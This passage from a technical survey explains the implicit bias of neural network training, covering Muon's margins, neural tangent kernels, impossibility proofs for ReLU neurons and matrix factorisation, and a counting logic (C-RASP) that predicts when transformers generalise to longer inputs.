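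Muon, a newer optimiser used to train large language models, shows how sensitive these formulas can be. It treats each layer's weights, and so their gradient, as a matrix. The singular values of the gradient matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. Idealised Muon keeps the directions but sets every nonzero singular value to one. This is the steepest step relative to the spectral norm (the largest singular value), so idealised Muon maximises the spectral-norm margin in linear classification. Computing this step exactly takes a lot of computation, so the usual implementation approximates it. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of all its entries) plus ε = 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards one.

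Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this implementation instead maximises the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the division produces a matrix with tiny entries, and the polynomial then does little more than multiply it by 3.4445. Five applications multiply it by about 485, so the step is proportional to the gradient.

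Their simplest example has one training input, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The spectral solution gives the two diagonal entries equal weight, while the Frobenius solution gives the first twice the weight of the second. With ε removed and the polynomial applied five times, the first weight is between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second, which matches neither solution. Wu and colleagues recovered the spectral solution by using a different polynomial and applying it more times as training went on. Their theorems cover linear classifiers trained on the full dataset and leave open whether large networks behave similarly late in training.

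### Very wide networks as kernel methods

So far the models compute linear functions, or one increasing function of a linear sum. The main extension to ordinary nonlinear networks depends on making them very wide. If a network's parameters θ move only slightly from their starting values θ₀, its output is approximately

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(θ₀, x)

Here ∇f(θ₀, x) lists how much the output on x changes with each parameter. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ, so the result for linear regression applies with ∇f(θ₀, x) in place of the input. Gradient descent on squared error reaches the interpolating solution whose parameters are nearest to their starting values.

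Computing the resulting function requires only the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ₀, x)·∇f(θ₀, x′), which measures how much a small step that raises the output on x′ also raises it on x. Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and, according to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), proved that when every layer's width goes to infinity, it approaches a fixed limit and stays there for any bounded training time. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) notes that training then approximates a convex problem, which has no local minima to get stuck in. This removes one of Mitchell's obstacles, that two runs on the same data can end in different minima. The random starting function still affects the result unless we choose initial parameters that make the network output zero everywhere.

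Starting with large enough parameters also puts many networks of any width in this regime, according to a result by Chizat and co-authors that Woodworth and colleagues cite. In the diagonal network, for example, the tangent kernel at the start of training is 8α² x·x′, which is the kernel of ordinary linear regression up to a constant factor, and the network's bias approaches the Euclidean norm as α grows.

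### Learnability and spectral bias

A kernel and a distribution of inputs together determine a set of eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, …, the basic patterns from which we can build other functions. An eigenfunction keeps its shape when we average it against the kernel: the average of K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over x′ is eᵢφᵢ(x), where the number eᵢ is its eigenvalue. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) uses the eigenvalues to estimate how much of each pattern a kernel method will learn from n examples. The learnability of φᵢ is

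Lᵢ = eᵢ/(eᵢ + k)

with k chosen so that all the Lᵢ add up to n. If the target contains a certain amount of φᵢ, the trained model contains on average a fraction Lᵢ of that amount. The formula is an approximation, averaged over random training sets, for a kernel method that fits its training data exactly. The table shows it for a kernel with three nonzero eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalue | Learnability, n = 1 | Learnability, n = 2 | Learnability, n = 3 |
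|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1 |

Each new example adds exactly one to the total learnability, and early examples mostly raise the learnability of patterns with large eigenvalues. A kernel with three equal eigenvalues would have a learnability of 1/3 for every pattern after one example. That is better for the third pattern and worse for the first, but the total is the same. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, a kernel can do better on some functions only by doing worse on others.

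The eigenvalues also determine which patterns the model learns first. Under gradient flow with a fixed kernel and plentiful data, the error on φᵢ shrinks as exp(−eᵢt). A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.01 therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn as one with an eigenvalue of 1.

This helps explain spectral bias, the finding that networks learn low frequencies first. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves. For the tangent kernels of standard networks, lower-frequency waves generally have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner and from fewer examples.

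Xu and colleagues and, separately, Rahaman and colleagues observed in work published in 2019 that networks fit data from low to high frequency, according to *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Xu's group called this the frequency principle. For general nonlinear networks it remains an informal description, a more specific version of Mitchell's "smooth interpolation". Zhang and colleagues note that in the kernel regime, an exact function that doesn't depend on the training data can express this preference for low frequencies.

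### Predictions from real data

The learnability formula requires the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for real inputs, and finding them usually means building and analysing a huge matrix. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives a shortcut for kernels that don't change when we rotate all the inputs together, including the tangent kernels of wide fully connected networks. It uses only the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how the input values vary together, and a breakdown of the target into polynomials.

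The covariance matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions and the variance γ of the data along each. The approximate eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials in these directions. A polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the directions in its leading term, counting repeats, times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

Suppose that constant is 1 for every degree and the data have variance 0.2 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A linear function of the first direction has eigenvalue 0.2, a quadratic function of it has 0.2² = 0.04, and a linear function of the second has 0.01. The kernel method therefore learns the quadratic function of the first direction before the linear function of the second. The description "prefers low-degree polynomials" would give the wrong order here, because the bias depends on the data as well as the kernel.

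Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for normally distributed data in two limiting cases. In experiments, it also predicted how test error falls with more examples on two datasets of real photographs, SVHN and ImageNet, and one of synthetic images, CIFAR-5m. It worked less well on simpler data that is further from a normal distribution, such as handwritten digits and tables. It failed when the kernel was too narrow compared with the spread of the data, and for some kernels when the data varied in too few directions.

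These predictions depend on a fixed kernel, but in many networks the kernel changes as training adapts the network's features to the data. Some of the resulting biases can't be described with a fixed kernel. In the diagonal network, the L1 norm governs training from very small initial weights, and no kernel's norm matches it. The kernel description therefore can't account for the drop in the number of examples needed from 1,000 to roughly 35. Woodworth and colleagues argue that this feature-learning regime is more relevant to explaining the success of deep learning.

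Kernel eigenvalues may still predict the order of learning when a network learns features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks that did learn features, each on a single polynomial target, and measured how long the error took to fall to 0.1. The networks learned targets with larger eigenvalues faster, but the time grew as the inverse square root of the eigenvalue. A target with a hundredth of another's eigenvalue would thus take about ten times as long to learn, compared with a hundred times as long under a fixed kernel.

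## Proofs that no such formula exists for other networks

For most networks, nobody has found a regularisation function, though one may still exist. For some small models, researchers have proved that none exists. The smallest is a single ReLU neuron, which computes max(0, w·x). Vardi and Shamir proved that no useful function of the weights describes where its training ends. This rules out the Euclidean norm, which works for strictly increasing activation functions such as the sigmoid.

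### A single ReLU neuron

The theorem covers training from zero weights with squared error and gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Any regularisation function R that correctly describes where this training ends must have the same value at every weight vector, except perhaps at zero, so it can't favour one nonzero weight vector over another.

The proof starts from three training examples, where g is a number that we can choose.

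| Input | Label | w·x for the weights (5, −1, s) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 | 18 |
| (0, g, g) | 0 | g(s − 1) |

The two positive labels force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. The label 0 only requires w·x to be zero or negative, because the ReLU turns every negative value into 0. Any s up to 1 therefore fits, and the proof uses the solutions with s at most 0. Of these, (5, −1, 0) has the smallest norm. The table shows where training ends and what the trained neuron outputs on a new input.

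| g | Final value of s | Output on (0, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about −0.04 | about 0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 | about 0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 | about 0.21 |

The interpolating solutions are the same for g = 1, 2 and 5, but training ends at a different one for each value of g. A fixed order of preference would always pick the same one. Ranking functions instead of weights doesn't help, because a single ReLU neuron computes different functions for different weight vectors.

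Training has two phases. At first, the two examples with positive labels raise both w₁ and w₂. The neuron's output on the third input, g(w₂ + w₃), becomes positive, although its label is 0. To reduce this error, training pushes w₂ and w₃ down by equal amounts, so w₃ becomes negative. Meanwhile, the other two examples start to pull w₂ down towards −1.

The second phase begins when w₂ + w₃ reaches zero. From then on the neuron correctly outputs 0 on the third input, and that example has no further effect. The other two inputs have a third component of 0, so w₃ stays fixed while w₁ and w₂ move to 5 and −1. A larger g gives the third example more influence in the first phase, so w₃ falls further before it stops. If g is 0, the third input consists of zeros and w₃ never moves.

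This can't happen with a strictly increasing activation function, because each label then requires one exact value of w·x. With ReLU, an example labelled 0 can change the direction of the weights early in training, even though the smallest-norm solution also fits that example.

### From one norm to every function

The example rules out the Euclidean norm, which would select s = 0 every time. Any other candidate R must have the same value at all four endpoints, because each endpoint must have the smallest R among solutions that include the other three. The rest of the proof extends this equality to all other weight vectors.

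Rotating the three inputs rotates the training path, and multiplying the labels by a positive number stretches it by the same factor. R is therefore still equal at the endpoints for g = 0 and g = 5 after we rotate and rescale them together. One endpoint, (5, −1, 0), has length 5.10, and a perpendicular step of length 0.21 leads from it to the other. So for any nonzero w, R is the same at w and at w + v whenever v is perpendicular to w and about 4% as long. Steps of other lengths in the direction of v can't lead to a lower R than at w, because they also lead to solutions.

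Such steps can take two nearby weight vectors of equal length to a common point, so the two have the same R. A chain of such pairs connects any two vectors of equal length, so R can depend only on length. Each step also makes the vector about 0.08% longer without changing R, so R has the same value at a series of lengths that grows without limit. Longer steps can reach any greater length and never lead to a lower R, so R never falls as the length grows. Because R never falls and keeps returning to the same value, it must be constant.

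The proof is for three weights, but adding zeros to the inputs extends it to any larger number.

### One hidden neuron

Adding an output weight gives v·max(0, w·x), the simplest ReLU network with a hidden layer. Du and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so training that starts near zero ends with ‖w‖ almost equal to |v|, a property Vardi and Shamir call balancedness. They found that a function R can favour balanced settings over unbalanced ones, but must be constant across all balanced settings except zero.

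Balancedness doesn't affect the network's predictions. Doubling w and halving v changes the balance but not the function, and each nonzero function that the network can compute with a positive v has exactly one balanced setting. The surviving preference therefore selects one of many parameter settings that compute the same function, without favouring any function over another.

This result is less secure than the one for a single neuron because it assumes that, for g = 5, the quantity corresponding to s approaches a negative limit as the starting value of v shrinks. Vardi and Shamir checked this only by simulation. They trained the network on the same examples, with g = 0 and g = 5, from starting values of v between 1 and 0.00001. The error always fell below 10⁻¹⁵, and for g = 5 the quantity seemed to approach a negative limit. A formula for all two-layer ReLU networks would also have to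 cover this one, so it couldn't express a general preference for small norms or for few nonzero weights.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

A formula can also fail for networks without ReLUs. In matrix completion, a learner sees some entries of a matrix and must fill in the rest. The position of an entry is the input and its value is the output. We can write the matrix as X = UUᵀ, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns exchanged, and train U instead of training the entries of X directly. This amounts to a two-layer network without activation functions. If U is as large as X, UUᵀ can equal any symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

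Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried to recover a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2, which has only two nonzero singular values, from 300 weighted sums of its entries. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 distinct entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. Gradient descent on U still came close to the original when it took small steps from a small starting point. Its solutions had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. With only 25 measurements, too few to recover the matrix, gradient descent still tended to find solutions with a low nuclear norm.

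Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that as the steps and the starting values shrink towards zero, training ends exactly at the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that AB = BA for every pair. The order in which training corrects its errors then doesn't matter, and the path stays within a limited family of matrices, much as the weights in linear regression remain a weighted sum of the inputs. Any interpolating solution that the path approaches within this family has the smallest nuclear norm. If the matrices don't commute, the order does matter, and even with two measurements, some sequence of small steps can generally reach almost any allowed matrix. A proof therefore has to take into account the path that training actually follows.

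*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) extended the theorem to products of any number of matrices, with the same nuclear norm at every depth. It also gave a reason to doubt that norms were the right way to describe the bias, as *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) recounts. Training from small starting values makes large singular values grow faster and small ones grow more slowly, and greater depth strengthens this effect. The nuclear norm doesn't change with depth, so it can't account for the difference.

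Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a matrix completion problem in which every norm of the matrix grows to infinity as the error goes to zero, while the matrix gets closer to a lower rank. Norm and rank can conflict, for example, in a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in two opposite corners, 0 in a third and an unknown x in the fourth. Its two singular values always multiply to 1. At x = 0 both are 1, so the nuclear norm is 2. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the nuclear norm is about five times as large, but the matrix is much closer to rank 1.

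Razin and Cohen changed the problem slightly, replacing an observed zero with a small nonzero number, because a solution at infinity could be dismissed as a special case. Their lower bounds on the norms then stay finite, but for any given norm, the bound can be made arbitrarily larger than that norm's smallest value among solutions that fit the data.

Li and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a 4 × 4 symmetric matrix. The observed entries are 1 in row 1, column 3, and 100 in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3, along with their mirror images. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm, 400, has rank 2. Gradient flow from vanishingly small starting values instead converges to a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002. The predicted entry in row 2, column 4 is 1 in the first matrix and 10,000 in the second.

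### What "low rank" still describes

Razin and Cohen conjectured that training minimises rank instead of a norm. In the 4 × 4 example, if the solution has rank 1, the entry in row 2, column 4 must be 100 × 100 / 1, but the top left entry could be any positive number. "Prefers low rank" is therefore an informal description that determines only some predictions.

Li and colleagues replaced it with an exact procedure, which they call greedy low-rank learning. It first runs gradient descent from a tiny starting point to find the best matrix of rank 1. If that matrix doesn't fit, the procedure allows one more rank, adds a tiny component in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and continues. It stops at the first matrix that fits.

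The reason is easiest to see when the learner observes the whole matrix. If U starts as a small multiple of the identity, every singular value of X starts at a tiny α. A singular value with target μ then stays near zero until about time log(1/α)/(2μ), when it rises quickly. With α at one millionth and targets of 10 and 1, the first rises at about time 0.7 and the second at about 6.9. Between those times, the matrix has almost exactly rank 1. Diagonal linear networks favour few nonzero weights for a similar reason, because each of their parameters also grows at a rate proportional to its size.

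Li and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, if the greedy procedure's rank-1 phase ends in a matrix that fits the data, gradient flow ends at the same matrix. For later phases, the match depends on further technical assumptions. Their experiments with 20 × 20 matrices of rank 3 support the match, because gradient descent followed the greedy procedure's path more closely when they used smaller starting values.

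The procedure is a formal description, since it yields every missing entry, but it gives no function to minimise, so we have to run it to find out where it ends. It is only a heuristic for finding low-rank solutions, just as Haussler's greedy method is only a heuristic for finding short rules.

### Two datasets with the same solutions

Zhang and colleagues describe a general way for formulas to fail, which they call two-point overlapping. From the same starting point, training ends at θ₁ on one dataset and at θ₂ on another, although both θ₁ and θ₂ fit both datasets. If training always ended at the unique solution with the lowest R, then R would have to be lower at θ₁ than at θ₂ for the first dataset and higher for the second. This is impossible even if R depends on the starting point.

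The example is a sigmoid neuron with an output weight, a/(1 + e^(−wx)), which starts at w = 0.922 and a = 2.868. One dataset contains only the input 1 with label 1, and the other contains only the input 12.307 with label 1.4. Training on the first ends near w = 0.08 and a = 1.92, while training on the second ends near w = 0.92 and a = 1.40. Both settings fit both examples, but on the new input −1 they give about 0.92 and 0.40. A sigmoid neuron without the output weight has an exact formula, so adding one parameter can be enough to rule out such a formula.

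In this example, an R with equal values at the two endpoints is still possible. Zhang and colleagues went further and constructed smooth activation functions for which any smooth R that depends only on the displacement from the starting point must be constant. They designed these functions for the proof, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

A second mechanism, one-point overlapping, applies to any positive, increasing and differentiable activation function. Training on several datasets starts from the same point and reaches the same endpoint, but arrives from different directions. For R to be smallest at the endpoint, its gradient there must point along the direction of arrival. It can't point along several independent directions at once, so it must be zero. Zhang and colleagues used this to rule out all strongly convex functions, such as the squared Euclidean norm,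 which curve upwards in every direction. Their result covers two-layer networks of any width, but only with a single training example, and they don't know how to extend it to more examples or more layers.

The same difficulty arises without a neural network. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) constructs a convex problem for which no regularisation function independent of the data distribution explains how well SGD generalises. A second construction rules out a broad class of functions that do depend on the distribution, including strongly convex ones. Vardi and Shamir point out that these problems were specially built, whereas theirs is the standard task of training a neuron.

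### Approximate and data-dependent formulas

The Euclidean norm still approximately describes the bias of a ReLU neuron. Vardi and Shamir proved that training from zero never ends at weights more than twice as long as the shortest interpolating solution, w*. Their argument works for any activation function that never decreases. Each example then moves the weights in a direction that doesn't take them further from w*, so the final distance to w* is at most the initial distance, ‖w*‖, and the final weights are at most 2‖w*‖ long.

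In the example with g = 5, the trained weights are only 0.08% longer than the shortest solution. A bound on the norm is useful because standard theorems turn it into a guarantee about average error on new data. It is much less informative about the error on a particular input. The final weights may differ from w* by as much as the length of w*, so the bound allows an error on that input as large as the largest output w* could give for any input of the same size.

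Another response is to let R depend on the training data. Vardi and Shamir, like Zhang and colleagues, note that a trivial R of this kind always exists, namely the function that takes its lowest value at whatever solution training reaches. This function is as unhelpful as the list of outputs that satisfies Mitchell's definition. A useful R would depend on the data in some simple way that we can calculate before training.

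Such functions do exist for some models. If we stop linear regression early, after t steps of size η from zero, the weights are exactly those that minimise the training error plus a penalty. According to a formula by Ali and colleagues, the penalty on the squared weight in a direction where the inputs have a mean square of s is

λ = s/((1 − ηs)⁻ᵗ − 1)

With s = 1 and η = 0.01, λ is about 0.58 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 500. The penalty depends on the training inputs through s, but we can calculate it without training anything.

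### Estimating a penalty from a trained network

For larger networks, where nobody can derive such a penalty, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure it. Suppose that the trained parameters θ̂ minimise the loss L plus some unknown penalty R. At a minimum the slopes of the two must cancel, so

∇R(θ̂) = −∇L(θ̂)

We can compute the right-hand side. We then choose a family of penalties, such as λ‖θ‖², and find the λ whose gradient 2λθ̂ comes closest to it. A network with a million parameters supplies a million equations for this one unknown. Rudoler and colleagues call the method gradient matching and measure the fit by

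R²grad = 1 − ‖∇L + ∇R‖²/‖∇L‖²

A value of 1 means the gradients cancel exactly, and 0 means the fitted penalty does no better than no penalty.

They first tested the method on ReLU networks trained with known L1 and L2 penalties. It recovered intermediate penalties quite accurately. Very small penalties affected training too little to measure. Very large ones pushed most weights so close to zero that the method couldn't distinguish the L2 penalty from the L1 penalty, which they had smoothed near zero.

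Rudoler and colleagues next tested their method on early stopping in linear regression with ten inputs, where Ali and colleagues' formula gives the right answer. The full penalty is a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with 55 unknown numbers, but one trained model gives only ten equations. They recovered the whole matrix by combining ten models trained on the same inputs with different labels. They also fitted a simpler penalty, with one number per weight, to a single model. This penalty differed from the true one, but retraining with it instead of early stopping gave exactly the same weights. So a penalty can reproduce one trained model and still describe the bias incorrectly.

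They then studied dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. Theorists had found that in linear models, dropout acts like an L2 penalty that adapts to the data. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 networks of various sizes and dropout rates to classify handwritten digits and fitted a plain L2 penalty to each, but the fit was poor. For ten of the networks, they also replaced dropout with the fitted penalty and retrained from the same initial weights.

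| Training method | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| Neither dropout nor penalty | 97.86% |
| Fitted L2 penalty | 97.85% |

All the networks classified every training example correctly, so the difference is entirely in how they generalise. The fitted penalties, with λ around one billionth, reproduced none of the benefit of dropout. This is evidence that a plain L2 penalty does not explain dropout in these networks, but a more complicated penalty might.

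Gradient matching can only select among proposed penalties, and it distinguishes poorly between those with similar gradients. A more basic limit is that, with squared error, the gradient of the loss is zero at every interpolating solution in the impossibility proofs, so there is nothing for the penalty's gradient to match. Rudoler and colleagues can also compare individual training steps with the gradient, but plain gradient descent follows the gradient exactly, so there is no deviation to measure. Gradient matching can therefore show what early stopping or dropout adds to gradient descent, but not why gradient descent prefers one interpolating solution to another.

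### What the proofs leave open

The theorems for neurons concern squared error. Vardi and Shamir say classification losses are easier to handle, and other researchers have extended the maximum-margin results to some nonlinear networks. Vardi and Shamir expect similar difficulties in ReLU networks of any depth and width, but in the limit of infinite width the kernel description gives an exact formula. These results are compatible because a proof about one neuron shows only that no formula covers every ReLU network, and very wide networks can still have one.

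The proofs also require a single function R to work for every possible dataset. Zhang and colleagues note that such a function may still give partial information about where training ends, and they leave open whether dependence on the data helps networks generalise.

Restricting the data can make an exact formula possible again. Suppose all the training labels of a ReLU neuron are positive. To fit them, w·x must equal the label on every example, so the argument for linear regression applies. If training starts from zero weights and reaches zero error, it ends at the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. The formula fails in Vardi and Shamir's example only because one of the three labels is 0.

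## A logic that predicts when transformers generalise to longer inputs

Researchers have used logic to describe part of the inductive bias of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. This differs from a regularisation function, which describes a bias by ranking solutions with a number. The researchers defined a small language of counting rules and compared it with what transformers learn. If a task has a rule in this language, transformers can usually learn it from short inputs and then handle longer ones, but otherwise they usually fail on the longer inputs. This is probably the best case so far for describing a neural network's bias in logic.

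Length generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. It is a good test of inductive bias because the training data don't determine the outputs on longer inputs.

### Attention as a way of counting

A transformer reads a sequence of symbols and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. First, for each position i, a step called attention scores every position up to and including i, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information at those positions. A small network then processes the result at each position separately. Many transformers also add a positional encoding, a list of numbers that marks each position, so that the transformer can use the order of the symbols more easily.

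If all the scores are equal, attention takes a plain average. If each position holds 1 when its symbol is an a and 0 otherwise, the average at position i is the fraction of a's so far, and the same parameters compute it at any length. Transformers are less suited to stepping through a sequence and updating a memory at every symbol, because they have a fixed number of layers however long the input is.

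### The RASP-L conjecture

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues restricted RASP to programs they expected transformers to learn easily. Their version, RASP-L, has no loops and uses only small integers. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

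Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution is a simple RASP-L program, and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. They suggested this may be because transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. Taken literally, this would be a complete preference ordering, like a strict preference for the shortest decision tree. They made the weaker claim that RASP-L predicts which tasks transformers will generalise on, whether or not the trained weights resemble the program.

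Transformers generalised well on four tasks with short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Models trained to count sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150. Generalisation was poor on three tasks without short programs: addition, copying a string with repeated symbols, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd). On addition and parity, the models did no better than chance on inputs only five symbols longer than those in training.

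The conjecture also predicted the effects of changing a task. Addition becomes easier to program if the model writes the last digit first, because it can then work out each carry from the digits it has just written. Labels that mark which digits belong together also make it easier. With both changes, most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers with the longest possible carries. With labels but the usual digit order, models failed on these problems until Zhou and colleagues included more long carries in the training data.

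In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) doubted that having a short program makes a task easy to learn. They expected a large, randomly initialised transformer to mix many computations chaotically until it found a useful one to focus on. Another weakness of the conjecture was that RASP-L lacked a complete formal definition, so failing to find a program for a task didn't prove that none existed.

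### Counting and comparing in C-RASP

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) defined a more precise language called C-RASP. A program can test which symbol is at a position, count the positions up to and including the current one that have some property, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the answers with "and" and "not". Every program is equivalent to a formula in a temporal logic with counting, which describes what has happened so far in a sequence. Its formulas can compare counts, as in "there have been more a's than b's", while ordinary temporal logic can express conditions such as "there has been an a".

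The program for that last statement has three lines:

A(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold an a

B(i) = the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a b

M(i) = "B(i) < A(i)"

The table shows its values on the string abbaa. The answer for the whole string is the value of M at the last position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
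| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

A transformer can run this program by averaging. With a marker placed before the string, attention computes A(i)/(i + 1) and B(i)/(i + 1), and the small network that follows compares them. Dividing both counts by the same number doesn't change which is larger, so the same weights work at every length. Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program can be translated into a transformer in this way.

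Parity has no such program, even for strings made only of 1s. In these strings, the number of 1s up to position i is i. Comparing sums of counts then means comparing two linear functions of i, such as 2i and i + 7, and the result can change only once as i grows. Any property defined this way is eventually always true or always false. If the program counts the positions with that property, the count eventually stays fixed or rises by 1 at every step, so it is again linear. Nesting counts inside counts therefore still produces only properties that eventually stop changing, whereas the answer to "is the number of 1s odd?" changes at every step.

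### A theorem about an idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) extended C-RASP with two kinds of positional information. Programs can use periodic facts, such as whether a position is even, and local ones, such as whether the previous symbol was an a. A program can now solve parity for strings that contain only 1s by checking whether the last position is odd. But if there are 0s among the 1s, the last position no longer determines the number of 1s, and Huang and colleagues proved that no program in the extended language can solve parity either.

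They then proved a guarantee for an idealised learner. For each n, it considers transformers that accept up to n symbols and in which the effect of position depends only on the distance between positions. It sees the correct output for every input of up to n/2 symbols and discards every transformer that gets any of them wrong. From the rest, it chooses a transformer Tₙ whose value of a regulariser R is within 1/n of the lowest possible:

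R(Tₙ) ≤ inf R(T) + 1/n

R increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the number of bits used to store each parameter, and the size and rank of various weight matrices. It also includes the sum, over all layers, heads and positions j, of

|p₁ᵀKᵀQpⱼ|²

Here pⱼ is the positional encoding of position j, and K and Q are the matrices that produce the attention scores. The product is the part of a score that comes from position alone. This term discourages accidental attention between distant positions, which training on short inputs can't correct because those positions never occur together in them.

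The theorem uses an imaginary device called a Limit Transformer, which accepts inputs of any length but stores its parameters with finite precision. Huang and colleagues require its positional encodings to repeat after some number of positions, and any other effect of position on attention to depend only on distance and vanish beyond a fixed range. Their Theorem 7 states that two conditions on a target function are equivalent:

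- A Limit Transformer that meets these requirements can compute the target.
- The learner's values of R stay bounded, and there is some N₀ such that for every n > N₀, Tₙ is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols.

The proof works like candidate elimination. A bound on R leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, even though the transformers can be arbitrarily wide. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only correct algorithms remain. Every program in the extended language translates into a suitable Limit Transformer, so the guarantee covers every task that such a program can solve.

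Huang and colleagues also proved that no suitable Limit Transformer exists for some tasks. Suppose one person has the first half of an input and another has the second half, each of length N. If a suitable Limit Transformer can do the task, the first person needs to send only about log N bits for the second to complete the computation. Copying an arbitrary string requires far more bits than that, so no suitable Limit Transformer can do it. The same argument applies to adding numbers of any length.

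### Testing the prediction

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. The tasks were eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. The transformers generalised on all 13 languages that have programs and failed on the other four, for which Huang and colleagues had proved that no program exists. Results on the algorithmic problems also matched the theory.

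One of the tasks transformers failed, called the flip-flop task, looks very easy. It is to recognise strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b, which is like remembering the latest setting of a switch. LSTMs, an older type of network that updates a memory at each symbol, had done well across these 17 languages in earlier work, so the failures reflect a bias of transformers and not just the difficulty of the tasks.

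In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) determined exactly which regular languages have programs in C-RASP without positional information, and gave an efficient algorithm for checking whether a given language does. Surprisingly, the language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa has a program, but the language of strings built from ab and aabb doesn't.

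The difference appears when a transformer has to track its position within a block without direct access to the last symbol. In the first language, b and bba both contain one more b than a. A program can distinguish them by counting how often the b's have taken the lead and how often that lead has reached two. After b, the second count is one less than the first, and after bba they are equal. The same method fails in the second language. In both aabba and abaab, the a's have taken the lead twice and reached a lead of two once, but aabba is one symbol into a new block, while abaab is one symbol from the end of one.

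Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 125 regular languages and tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages with programs, but their accuracy collapsed on the others. However, for each language the researchers chose the model size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings, and their main results show the best of up to five successful runs. The successes therefore show that training can find a solution that generalises, but not that it usually does. This selection also makes the failures more convincing, because even the best runs failed.

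### Predicting how many layers a task needs

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) derived a more detailed prediction in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*. They proved that transformers with k layers can recognise exactly the languages whose programs nest counts up to k deep. This holds for transformers that have no positional encodings and that round their numbers to a fixed precision, except during the averaging in attention.

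Their test used strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbba, which has three blocks. According to the theory, a transformer needs n − 2 layers to predict which symbols can come next in strings with n blocks. They trained transformers on strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 400, counting a string as correct only if every prediction was right. The table shows some of their results, as percentages.

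| Blocks | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 11 | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 37 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 19 | 52 | 75 | 95 |

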